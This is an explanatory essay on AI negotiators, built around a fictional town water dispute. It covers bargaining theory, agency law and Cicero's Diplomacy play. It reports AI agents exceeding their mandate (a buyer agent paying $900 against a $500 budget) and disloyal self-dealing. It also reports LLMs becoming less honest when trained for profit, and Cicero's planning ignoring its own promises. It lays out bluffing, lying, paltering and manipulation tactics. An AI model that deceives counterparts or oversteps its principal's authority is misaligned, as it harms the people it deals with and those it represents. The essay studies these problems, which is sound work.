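# AI Agents That Negotiate for People: Deception, Accountability and Public Deliberation

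## What it means for an AI to negotiate for someone

In automated negotiation, software exchanges offers with another party on behalf of a person, an organisation or a state. Programs that do this by fixed rules have existed for decades. Most current systems instead use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to predict and generate language, so they can argue, reassure and make promises in ordinary sentences as well as name a price. This means they could, at least in principle, be used where bargaining is mostly talk, such as between neighbouring towns, parties in a coalition, or governments.

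A fictional case illustrates the basic terms. Millford, a town of 9,000 people, lies downriver from Eastbrook, which owns the only reservoir. After a dry spring, Millford needs a million cubic metres of water to get through the summer, but the two councils have stopped speaking. Millford's council hands the dispute to an AI negotiator, a software system that exchanges offers and arguments for someone else. The system corresponds with Eastbrook's town clerk for four days. On the fifth morning, it accepts a price on Millford's behalf.

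Millford is the principal, the party for whom the system negotiates. The system's mandate is what the council authorised it to seek, concede and accept. Here, the one-line mandate was to buy the water, pay no more than $500,000 and keep relations civil.

### The room for a deal

If the talks fail, Millford's cheapest other source of water is a mix of tanker lorries and emergency wells, which would cost $500,000. Negotiators call this fallback the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. It determines Millford's reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept. Eastbrook's alternative is to sell the same water to an irrigation district for $300,000, so it will not take less. The prices from $300,000 to $500,000 form the zone of possible agreement, and the $200,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain that a deal makes available.

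At $420,000, Millford is $80,000 better off than with its tankers, and Eastbrook is $120,000 better off than with the irrigation district. Any other price in the zone divides the same $200,000 differently. If the irrigation district had offered $550,000, the zone would be negative. Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching sheet, that parties in this position will not settle unless one of them changes its limit.

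Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, objects to treating the alternative to a deal as independent of the other side. Married couples, sole suppliers and dockworkers' unions will most likely still be dealing with the same counterpart after a refusal, and their best alternative may be to keep saying no while they go on talking. He suggests considering all the consequences of a "no". For Millford these include a summer of relying on tankers and an angrier neighbour in Eastbrook next year, so $500,000 may be the wrong limit. The right limit can also change during the negotiation. If a wet June fills the wells, a mandate written in May will still authorise a price that the town should now refuse.

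When price is the only issue, one town's extra dollar is the other's loss, but this need not be true when there are more issues to negotiate. Suppose the towns must also divide control over how much water leaves the reservoir in August, when Millford's cannery runs, and how full the reservoir is in winter, when Eastbrook worries about floods. Full control of each is worth the following to each town, in thousands of dollars, and half the control is worth half as much.

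| | To Millford | To Eastbrook |
|---|---|---|
| August releases | 300 | 100 |
| Winter level | 100 | 300 |

If they split both issues evenly, each town gets 150 + 50 = 200. If Millford takes August and Eastbrook takes winter, each gets 300, which is 100 more, without either having to be generous.

To find that trade, somebody has to learn what the other side cares about most. People often miss such trades. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, cite a three-player chip-trading game in which groups without AI help captured about 54 per cent of the attainable gain, a shortfall that the earlier researchers put down to cautious trades and a fondness for even, one-for-one swaps. Lying can have the same effect. If Millford's system pretends to care deeply about the winter level, hoping for payment when it gives way, the clerk may believe it and both towns may drift back to the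 even split. (When candour is nonetheless too risky is a matter for formal models of bargaining.)

### Advisor, coach and delegate

The council could have used the same software and done more of the work itself. Zhu and colleagues, at Harvard and Google DeepMind, gave people access to one model in three roles.

An advisor proposes a move, with a reason, before the person has acted. Millford's mayor would read "offer $340,000" and then send it, change it or ignore it. A coach comments only after the mayor has drafted her own offer, so she has to think of the move herself. A delegate writes and sends the offer itself. In the experiment, people could read the delegate's reasons but could not veto or edit what it did, though they could choose at each turn whether to use it. Millford's council gave up even that choice for four days, but it still wrote the mandate. It could also have kept the right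 to approve the final terms, leaving only the haggling to the delegate.

The person who formally controls a negotiation may not be the one who shapes its terms. Users of the advisor sent its recommended offer unmodified 70.6 per cent of the time, whereas people with the coach kept their own first offer 69.5 per cent of the time. Users may have accepted the advisor's offers because they were good, but a mayor who approves most of what an advisor drafts is less the author of the deal than the word "advisor" implies.

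### The principal–agent problem

The principal–agent problem arises because an agent may want something different from the person they act for, the principal, and usually knows more about what happened in the negotiation. An estate agent on commission, for instance, may prefer a quick sale to three more weeks of work for a slightly better price. Principals try to limit the problem by monitoring agents, tying their pay to results and punishing disloyalty, all of which costs money.

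Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate the law of agency with an example. A principal tells an assistant to send a document overnight for up to $100 but does not name a courier. The assistant has implied authority to choose one, because the law lets an agent do what it reasonably understands the task to require. If the assistant spends $150 and that exceeds the authority given, the assistant owes the extra $50. An agent also has a duty of loyalty, so the assistant may not find a cheaper courier and keep the difference.

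Software fits this scheme badly. It has no money to repay and no career to lose, so the penalties that deter a human agent must fall on some person or company, or on nobody. It can also exceed its instructions. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an example from research on AI agents haggling for buyers and sellers, in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on a phone and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. That failure is easy to detect because the instructions included a figure. Millford's instruction to "keep relations civil" is harder to check. Nobody had told the system not to offer Eastbrook the town's vote on the regional water board in exchange for a discount, though a human official would probably have known not to.

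Loyalty is harder to check. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI shopper that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the AI has an arrangement with the more expensive seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. Millford would be in the same position if the vendor of its negotiator had a larger contract with the irrigation district. It is also unclear whose wishes a perfectly loyal system should follow. Millford's cannery, farmers and households would fill in the table above with different figures, and someone has to choose among those figures before any software can pursue "the town's" interest.

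### Bluffs, lies, broken promises and manipulation

Suppose Eastbrook's clerk asks the system how high Millford can go. Several kinds of conduct are open to it, and they differ morally:

- Withholding: the system declines to discuss limits.
- Bluffing about its limit: it writes that the council will never pay more than $350,000.
- Lying about facts: it writes that engineers have found a new aquifer under the football ground. They have found nothing.
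- Breaking a promise: it undertakes that Millford will send weekly well readings, and Millford never does. If the council planned that from the start, the promise was also a lie about its intentions. But here the software promises and the council has to perform, so a promise can fail without anyone having planned to break it.
- Manipulation: it infers from the clerk's messages that she dreads blame for a flood two winters ago, and mentions the flood whenever she hesitates. Every sentence may be true. The pressure works by exploiting her reasoning.

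A negotiator can also mislead with true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, "Our wells met demand last summer" creates a false impression if one of the wells has since run dry.

Definitions of deception vary in how much they cover. *Fifty Shades of Deception* (2018) defines it as any statement, behaviour or omission that intentionally misleads a counterpart. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) covers only lies, in which a speaker asserts something he believes to be false in order to deceive and disadvantage another. Both definitions require intent, and whether an LLM has beliefs or intentions is still disputed. A definition that suits AI negotiators better avoids this dispute by treating deception as causing another party to hold a false belief in pursuit of some other outcome.

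Human negotiators commonly tolerate withholding information and bluffing about one's limit, but they are much less forgiving of factual lies and false promises. In *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining tactics*, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000) had MBA students rate the appropriateness of 30 tactics. The ratings fell into five groups, with traditional competitive bargaining separate from lying and from false promises. Negotiators lie more often than these ratings might suggest. Sherwood reports an experiment by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker in which 96 MBA students bought truck parts from a supplier, knowing that the part would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 2 per cent told the truth, 43 per cent concealed it and 55 per cent lied about this material fact. Students in a simulation are not diplomats,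 but Sherwood finds similar results across several countries.

Even the tolerance for bluffing is contested. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, describes a seller who says $90,000 is the lowest price they will accept for a house but would accept $80,000. This is a lie by standard definitions, but Carson argues that it typically is not one, because negotiators do not expect each other to vouch for such statements. Sherwood, a philosopher, replies that a liar wants to be believed. He argues that if both sides openly agreed that claims about limits might be false, the claims would be empty and nobody would bother to make them.

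Strudler (2023) answers this well in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, arguing that people can accept that some of what they hear will be false without knowing which part, as players do in parlour games built on lying. He agrees with Sherwood, though, that negotiators do not in fact consent to lies, so he defends bluffing on the grounds that they assume the risk of being lied to. Someone who announces that he objects to bluffing and then sits down to play poker cannot complain when the others bluff. This defence holds only if people take the risk knowingly and voluntarily and it is fair to impose it on them, which rules out fooling the naive and lying about what is for sale. Within those limits, Strudler thinks bluffs protect each side from exploitation while the truth about prices gradually emerges.

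Lies about what each side would accept may also stop the truth from emerging. In Sherwood's example, a buyer would pay up to 90 per cent of list price and a seller would accept 75. The seller claims that no discount is possible and the buyer claims to have only 70 per cent, so a 15-point range in which both would agree looks like a 30-point gap. If they believe each other, they walk away. Dees and Cramton, who answered an earlier version of Strudler's view in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, take a middle position, that such deception is regrettable even where it is common.

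The sceptics seem to have the stronger case when it comes to political bargaining. Strudler's argument works best for one-off deals between experienced strangers with little prospect of trust. But Eastbrook did not choose its neighbour, the two towns will bargain again next summer, and the households that would suffer if a deal collapsed took no part in the negotiations. Acting for a principal does not justify lying either because, as Sherwood argues, an agent cannot acquire a permission to lie that the principal lacks.

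The practical objection to refusing to bluff is that a negotiator reveals whether they can go further as soon as someone asks, "Is that your best offer?" Sherwood recommends never discussing limits in any negotiation, so that refusing to answer reveals nothing. This takes discipline for a person, but might be easier to build into software, provided the software reliably follows the rule.

### Three questions, and the evidence on them

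Millford's case raises three questions that apply equally to companies and states. When do AI negotiators deceive or manipulate? Who is accountable for their agreements, meaning who must explain them and bear the consequences? What happens to deliberation, the exchange of reasons among people who may change their minds, when a machine does the bargaining? If Millford's council had negotiated for itself, the cannery owner and the farmers might have argued over August in public, and some of them might have changed their minds about what they wanted.

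Much of the evidence bears on the first question. Bargaining theory can show when honesty or delegation is advantageous under stated assumptions, but not how a given LLM will behave. The board game Diplomacy, which the program Cicero learned to play, leaves complete records, so researchers can compare promises with moves. But the game rewards betrayal, and its treaties affect no one outside it. In experiments between AI agents, researchers set the reservation values and can count every overspend and false claim, but no people take part, so the experiments can't show whether a person would be deceived or would object. Simulated diplomacy is closer in subject to real crises and treaties, but its designers invent the payoffs, and the outcomes affect no real citizens.

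Experiments in which people delegate show what they are willing to hand over and what they gain by it, but the stakes are usually small and the other players are usually strangers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out free conversation, lasting relationships and reputation, and they present its results as patterns of behaviour, not predictions about any particular deployed system. Trials and commercial use have real stakes, but companies decide what to publish and often have no comparison group.

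On accountability, legal sources can establish who is bound by a deal and who must pay under existing rules, but not whether the deal was wise. Rules made for contracts may also transfer poorly to treaties. Research on collective decisions is the best source on deliberation, since it can measure whether people change their views after exchanging reasons. Most of it covers discussions that don't end in a hard bargain, so applying it to a town that has delegated its negotiating means assuming that the findings carry over.

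## What bargaining theory predicts about honesty and delegation

If Millford and Eastbrook each knew what the water was worth to the other, they would only have to divide the $200,000 surplus. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out a division for two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required four things of it. No other available deal may be better for both. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. Taking away options that they would not have chosen must not change the result, and neither must a change in the units used to measure either person's satisfaction. Only one rule meets all four requirements, which is to choose the deal that maximises

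(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is what each party gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one.

At a price of p thousand dollars, Millford gains 500 − p and Eastbrook gains p − 300. The product (500 − p)(p − 300) is largest at p = 400, where each town gains 100 and the product is 10,000. At $420,000 it is 80 × 120 = 9,600. Whenever the parties can pay each other in money and both count it at face value, the rule gives them equal profits. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units of utility better off and Jack 5. Bill's units and Jack's are not comparable, so these figures don't show that Bill did better.

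Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four axioms than Nash and reached a different solution. The instruction "find a fair deal" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses the axioms.

This result depends mostly on the assumption of full knowledge. If Eastbrook wrongly believes that Millford's limit is $440,000, the same formula gives a price of $370,000, which saves Millford $30,000. Eastbrook has the same incentive to exaggerate, and if both towns do so, it can seem that no price would suit them both, as in Sherwood's example.

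### What private limits cost

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, modelled this with a game. A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Suppose that the seller's limit s and the buyer's limit b are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that each side knows only its own limit.

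Honest offers would not last. If every seller simply asked for s, a buyer who offered x would succeed with probability x and pay 3x/4 on average. For a buyer with b = 0.6, the expected gain is therefore x(0.6 − 3x/4). An honest offer of 0.6 yields 0.09, while an offer of 0.4 yields 0.12, because the better price more than makes up for the lost deals. Sellers can reason the same way. One point at which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, known as an equilibrium, is:

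- The seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4.
- The buyer bids 2b/3 + 1/12.

For the buyer's half of the check, the sellers' asks now range evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A bid of x gives the buyer an expected gain of (3/2)(x − 1/4)(b − 3x/4 − 1/16), which is largest when x = 2b/3 + 1/12.

The bid reaches the ask only if b ≥ s + 1/4. If s = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the seller asks 0.517 and the buyer bids 0.483, so there is no sale. Honest offers would have produced a sale at 0.5 and a gain of 0.1 each. The two sides lose this gain by shading their offers, although neither makes a mistake.

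Across all possible pairs, 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable deals, so the traders lose only about 16 per cent of the total possible gain. People seem to learn to play roughly this way. In the two experiments in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), buyers' and sellers' offers over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

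### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope that a better procedure would rescue the lost deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can rescue all of them under these conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single indivisible object, and both are risk-neutral about money.
- Each knows only their own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
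- The ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists.
- Either party can refuse to take part if, knowing their own valuation, they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

This result covers months of free conversation as well as sealed bids because of the revelation principle. In any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask each party for its limit in confidence and then play that party's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. A party that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Every bargaining game therefore has an equivalent in which people report honestly to a coordinator. To prove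 that no bargaining game can be fully efficient, it is enough to show that no such coordinator can be.

An AI negotiator built to maximise its principal's gain is subject to the theorem like any other player. Greater intelligence doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that both sides play perfectly. Two ideal negotiators would still lose the deal between 0.4 and 0.6. Shading a sealed bid only withholds information, but a system that bargains in sentences has to answer questions about its limit, and the same incentive then favours bluffing. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that training LLMs for profit made them stronger bargainers and less honest ones.

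The theorem's conditions do not always hold. If everyone knows that Millford's tankers would cost at least $400,000 and that the irrigation district would pay at most $400,000, the towns can trade at that price. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if the value they place on the object depends strongly enough on how much money they have. This could matter to a poor town making a large purchase. Political bargains also usually cover several issues, while the original theorem covers only one. Even in the two-asset model in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026), each party has three private values that it could misstate.

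### When cheap talk can be believed

Besides making offers, negotiators say things like "we are desperate", which are as easy to say when false as when true. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that people should sometimes believe it, but that it does not generally lead to efficient outcomes.

What a listener can believe depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from hers. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, repaired mistakes in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

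Suppose Millford's need for water is a number t from 0 to 1, known only to its AI negotiator, and a clerk in Eastbrook decides how much to release. The clerk wants to release exactly t, but Millford wants t + 0.1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the release and the amount it wants. If the clerk believed exact figures, Millford would add 0.1 to its need, so she can't believe them, but she can believe a cruder message. In the most informative equilibrium, Millford reports only whether its need is below or above 0.3, and she releases 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If its need is exactly 0.3, Millford wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two releases, so it never gains by sending the wrong message. If Millford wanted 0.25 or more above its need, the clerk would learn nothing from any message.

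When two towns haggle over a price, their interests are almost completely opposed. Whatever Millford's real limit is, it wants Eastbrook to think the limit is lower, so Eastbrook learns nothing from Millford's unsupported statements about it. But if the towns are only swapping control of August releases for control of the winter level, Millford has good reason to say truthfully that August matters more to it, because a lie would leave it with the winter level instead. This stops working if Millford can pretend to prize the winter level and then demand payment for giving it up. A negotiator therefore risks least by being candid about the order of its priorities and most by being candid about its limit.

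Even talk about price can sometimes be credible if misusing it has a drawback. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, analysed millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Buyers seem to read a round number as a sign that the seller wants a quick sale. Patient sellers have no reason to use one, since it would bring them lower offers.

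### A delegate that cannot give way

A principal may gain by sending a delegate who cannot make concessions. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument in the 1950s that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom of action. Suppose Millford's delegate has orders to pay at most $350,000 and no power to change them. Eastbrook can then have $50,000 of the surplus or nothing, so it should take the $50,000.

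This works only if Eastbrook knows about the orders, believes that Millford cannot change them and has not already bound itself in the same way. Using software avoids the risk that a human delegate will lose their nerve and exceed their orders, but the council can usually rewrite the software's instructions in a minute. If the council has kept the right to approve the final terms, Eastbrook can also ignore the delegate and wait for the council to call. Governments can find more convincing constraints, such as a legislature that might refuse to ratify an agreement. The political scientist Robert Putnam analysed such negotiations as two-level games.

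If both towns can commit, each may send a delegate with orders to secure $150,000 of the surplus. Millford's delegate will pay no more than $350,000, and Eastbrook's will accept no less than $450,000. The table gives the gains in thousands of dollars, with Millford's first.

| | Eastbrook's delegate is flexible | Eastbrook's delegate has fixed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Millford's delegate is flexible | 100, 100 | 50, 150 |
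| Millford's delegate has fixed orders | 150, 50 | 0, 0 |

Each council does best to fix its orders if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible otherwise. If they must choose at the same time and can't tell who will yield, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to fix its orders half the time. They then deadlock a quarter of the time, and each gains $75,000 on average, less than the $100,000 each would get if both were flexible.

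Talking first may help the councils avoid this, even if the talk does not itself change the payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analysed games with this kind of payoff and found that such talk helps, but cannot bring complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest. In a more encouraging model by Rasmusen, whoever expects the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the parties towards an even split.

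A principal can also gain by controlling how patient its delegate is. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the parties take turns making offers and the surplus loses value with each round. If the surplus keeps a fraction δ₁ of its value each round for the first proposer and δ₂ for the other party, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of it. With both fractions at 0.9, this share is 53 per cent. If the first proposer's fraction rises to 0.99, its share rises to 92 per cent. A human negotiator's patience depends partly on how much time they have, whereas a council can write any figure into an AI negotiator's instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested LLMs against each other and found that these patience settings, which both sides knew, were the strongest influence on how they divided the surplus. If both councils write in 0.99, the split is almost even again.

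### The case for cheaper negotiation

The argument for AI negotiators is strongest for deals that nobody currently attempts. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using a market shape how people organise economic activity. These transaction costs include the labour of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. AI could do much of this work very cheaply. Millford could use it to ask forty upstream farms about small purchases of water, none of which would justify a week of an official's time.

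Shahidi and colleagues also expect AI to help people who rarely negotiate. A family may buy a house once a decade from someone who sells houses every day, and software that draws on millions of transactions could narrow the gap in experience. A town of 9,000 that cannot afford a specialist in water contracts might benefit too. AI negotiators can also start early and pursue many deals at once, because their main cost is computing power.

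These are predictions, and Shahidi and colleagues say the overall effect on welfare remains an empirical question. They point out that when applying is easy, applications can flood employers and make it harder to find the right candidate. Eastbrook's clerk would similarly struggle to find the right offer if every town within a hundred miles sent her one each day.

Making negotiation easier also doesn't solve the problem of private limits. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, the parties bargain for only one round and lose nothing by doing so, yet 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals fail. Some of the burden of haggling may even be useful, because holding out is a way to show that one's limit is genuine. In the model from *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the parties reveal information faster when they lose more by waiting. If AI means they lose almost nothing by waiting, a week's silence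 from Millford is weak evidence of what it can afford.

### Rules that try to make honesty pay

Suppose each town's AI negotiator sends its limit, sealed, to a neutral program that announces either a price or "no deal". If the program splits the difference between the reported limits, it recreates Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, and both sides will shade their reports. To make honest reporting an equilibrium, the program has to build that shading into its own rule. With limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best it can do is approve a trade only when the buyer's limit b is at least 1/4 above the seller's limit s, at a price of (s + b + 1/2)/3.

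This program would have to announce "no deal" to parties with limits of 0.4 and 0.6, even though it could calculate from those limits that both would gain from trading at 0.5. If it let them trade, future users would learn to shade their limits again. It would also need the probability of each possible limit, which nobody has for a one-off dispute between two towns.

Its performance can be compared with that of other rules in the same example:

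| Rule | When the parties trade | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixed in advance at 1/2 | s ≤ 1/2 ≤ b | 75% |
| Best neutral program | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 84% |
| Broker maximising its own profit | b ≥ s + 1/2 | 50% |
| Program with an outside subsidy | b ≥ s | 100% |

A fixed price is simple, and because neither side can change it, each always does best by saying truthfully whether they would accept it. It saves the deal between a seller with a limit of 0.4 and a buyer with a limit of 0.6, but loses a more valuable one where the limits are 0.55 and 0.95. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Someone still has to choose the price without knowing either side's limit.

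It matters who runs the program. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker can profit from its control only by blocking some worthwhile trades. In this example, the broker eliminates half of the possible gain from trade and keeps half of what is left.

A subsidy can remove the inefficiency, but it is expensive. The program could charge the buyer s and pay the seller b, so that neither side's report affects its own price, and an outsider would cover the difference. In this example the smallest sufficient subsidy averages 1/6 per pair, which equals the average gain from efficient trade. Another option is to make participation compulsory. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an earlier scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieves honest reporting and efficient trade without a subsidy, but some participants expect to do worse than if they had not taken part. A national government could impose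 such a scheme on its towns, but sovereign states would have to agree to it.

Garratt and Pycia review research showing that trade also approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. This helps little when the parties have no one else to bargain with, as when a town has only one reservoir upstream or two states share a border.

Even if AI negotiators could not lie, Millford's council could still write a false limit of $440,000 into the mandate, and its system would pass the figure on. The theorem applies to the council and its software together. In an earlier draft, from September 2025, Shahidi and colleagues propose that both sides commit their AI negotiators in advance to ask every legally permitted question and disclose only the relevant answers. This would let a job applicant learn about maternity leave without revealing an interest in it, but it gives a buyer no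 reason to disclose what they would pay.

Checking documents is more promising. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. If Millford had a quote of only $320,000 for its tankers, it would want to show it to Eastbrook, so Eastbrook can infer from silence that the real quote is higher. That inference would undermine Sherwood's advice never to discuss limits. But a tanker company's quote is much easier to check than how much Millford's households would mind a dry August.

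Even when a rule rewards honesty, an LLM may not bid honestly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two LLMs in an auction where honest bidding is always the best strategy. One bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in 3.3 per cent of trials.

Parties in political bargaining often choose between whole packages of policies and cannot settle the difference in cash, so a theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s applies. If a rule can select any of three or more packages and the parties may rank them in any order, honesty is always the best strategy for every party only if one of them dictates the outcome. A neutral program that asked coalition partners to rank a dozen draft agreements would therefore sometimes give one of them a reason to misreport its ranking.

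## How Cicero negotiated in the game of Diplomacy

Meta built the program Cicero to play the board game Diplomacy. In 2022 it became the first program to match human players at the full game, including the free conversation between players. Meta released the code and a long technical account, so readers can trace how a plan becomes a promise and what happens to the promise afterwards.

### The rules that matter

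Seven players play Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe in 1901. The map has 75 regions, 34 of them supply centres, and the number of centres a player controls limits how many armies and fleets they can keep. A player who gains 18 centres wins outright. Most games end before anyone does, and the players share the score. In the games Cicero played, which stopped at the end of 1908, each share was proportional to the square of the player's number of centres. A player with 10 centres, against rivals with 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and none, would score 42 per cent.

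All units are equally strong, so a player can rarely advance alone. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes two rival units that try to enter Paris, one from Burgundy and one from Gascony, and both fail. If a unit in Picardy supports the one from Burgundy, the Burgundy unit wins two against one and enters. The supporting unit may belong to a third player, whom the Burgundy unit's player has to persuade to help.

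Players negotiate in private one-to-one conversations before each spring and autumn move. They then submit secret orders, which all take effect at once. Promises are not binding, so a player can agree to support an ally's army and then order an attack on it instead. The only consequence is how the other players choose to respond next season.

Earlier programs had mostly mastered two-player games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. By playing such a game against itself, a program can in principle learn a strategy that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee disappears when players need allies, because copies of a program may settle on habits that make no sense to people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this happened even without conversation. An algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy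 did poorly among several people because it ignored the norms its potential allies expected it to follow. A program that talks must also win the trust of players who have good reason to be suspicious of everyone.

Diplomacy is a limited test of negotiating for someone else, because Cicero had no principal to represent and no mandate to follow, and played only for its own score.

### How it predicted and chose moves

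Cicero had one component that planned moves and another that wrote messages. Both learned from a dataset of 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all.

The planner began by predicting what the other players would do. A model trained on the human games estimated each player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversation. On its own, this model was easily misled by false messages. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model put a 94 per cent chance on England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now put an 85 per cent chance on Belgium. People in human games seldom send such thanks unless there is an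 agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as strong evidence of one.

To correct for this, Cicero used a rule called piKL, which assumes that players want a high score but also tend to do what people usually do. The probability of a move a is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives the move, Q(a) is its expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly human habit counts. Suppose England has promised Cicero peace and has three possible moves. The last three columns give the piKL prediction for different values of λ.

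| England's move | Imitation model | Expected score | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 70% | 0.20 | 67.5% | 48.5% | 0.1% |
| Hold position | 25% | 0.22 | 25.8% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Attack Cicero | 5% | 0.30 | 6.7% | 25.6% | 99.8% |

At λ = 0.05, for instance, the three weights are 0.70 × e⁴ = 38.2, 0.25 × e⁴·⁴ = 20.4 and 0.05 × e⁶ = 20.2. Peace therefore has 38.2 of the total weight of 78.8, or 48.5 per cent. A player with a large λ follows custom and keeps to what the conversation implied, while one with a small λ is calculating and attacks when that is advantageous.

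Each move's expected score depends on what everyone else does, so Cicero repeated the calculation 256 times for each opponent, updating both players' likely moves each time. It could not determine how calculating an opponent was, so it drew λ from a range of values, as an earlier program did in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). The basic rule is well supported in games without conversation. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested it on 226 human games and found that, with λ at 0.1, it predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better.

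When Cicero chose its own move, it gave habit far less weight. It picked the move with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where λ was only 0.003. In England's position in the table, attacking would score 0.291 and keeping the peace 0.199, so Cicero would attack. Although the imitation model rates peace 14 times as likely as attacking, an attack would need to be worth only 0.8 percentage points more than peace for Cicero to prefer it.

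The expected scores came from another model, which was trained by self-play while staying close to human habits. Its inputs included the board and recent orders but no conversation, so it gave an attack on a neighbour the same value whether or not Cicero had just promised that neighbour peace. Cicero's planning also left out how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game. Apart from the small term for habit, nothing in its calculations penalised breaking a promise.

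### From a plan to a message

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote Cicero's messages. If it had only imitated human players, it would have written plausible messages with no connection to Cicero's plans. The team therefore trained the model to write messages that fitted an intent, meaning a set of orders for the sender and the recipient.

Records of past games show what players wrote and did, but not what they intended as they wrote. Brown and colleagues had a model label each message with the orders that the two players would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. Lies made this harder because liars' orders did not match their messages. The team therefore estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5 per cent most likely to do so from the labelling model's training data.

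During play, the intent behind each message had three parts:

- Cicero's own order for the current turn, which came from the planner.
- An order for the recipient. Cicero chose the one that was best for itself among those the recipient seemed reasonably likely to give.
- Orders for later turns, which came from a model that imitated people.

If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The same method could produce elaborate bargains. In an exchange that Meta published, Cicero, playing Germany, offered France peace in return for Munich and Holland. France asked for Liverpool and a promise not to attack London. Cicero accepted, and France promised to leave Munich in the autumn. Meta chose this example, so it shows Cicero performing well and may not be typical.

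Many of Cicero's draft messages were bad, so it filtered them before sending any. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense and contradictions, and together rejected 53 per cent of the drafts in the league games. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's intended order seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65 per cent of the messages that clashed with the intent, so some would still have got through.

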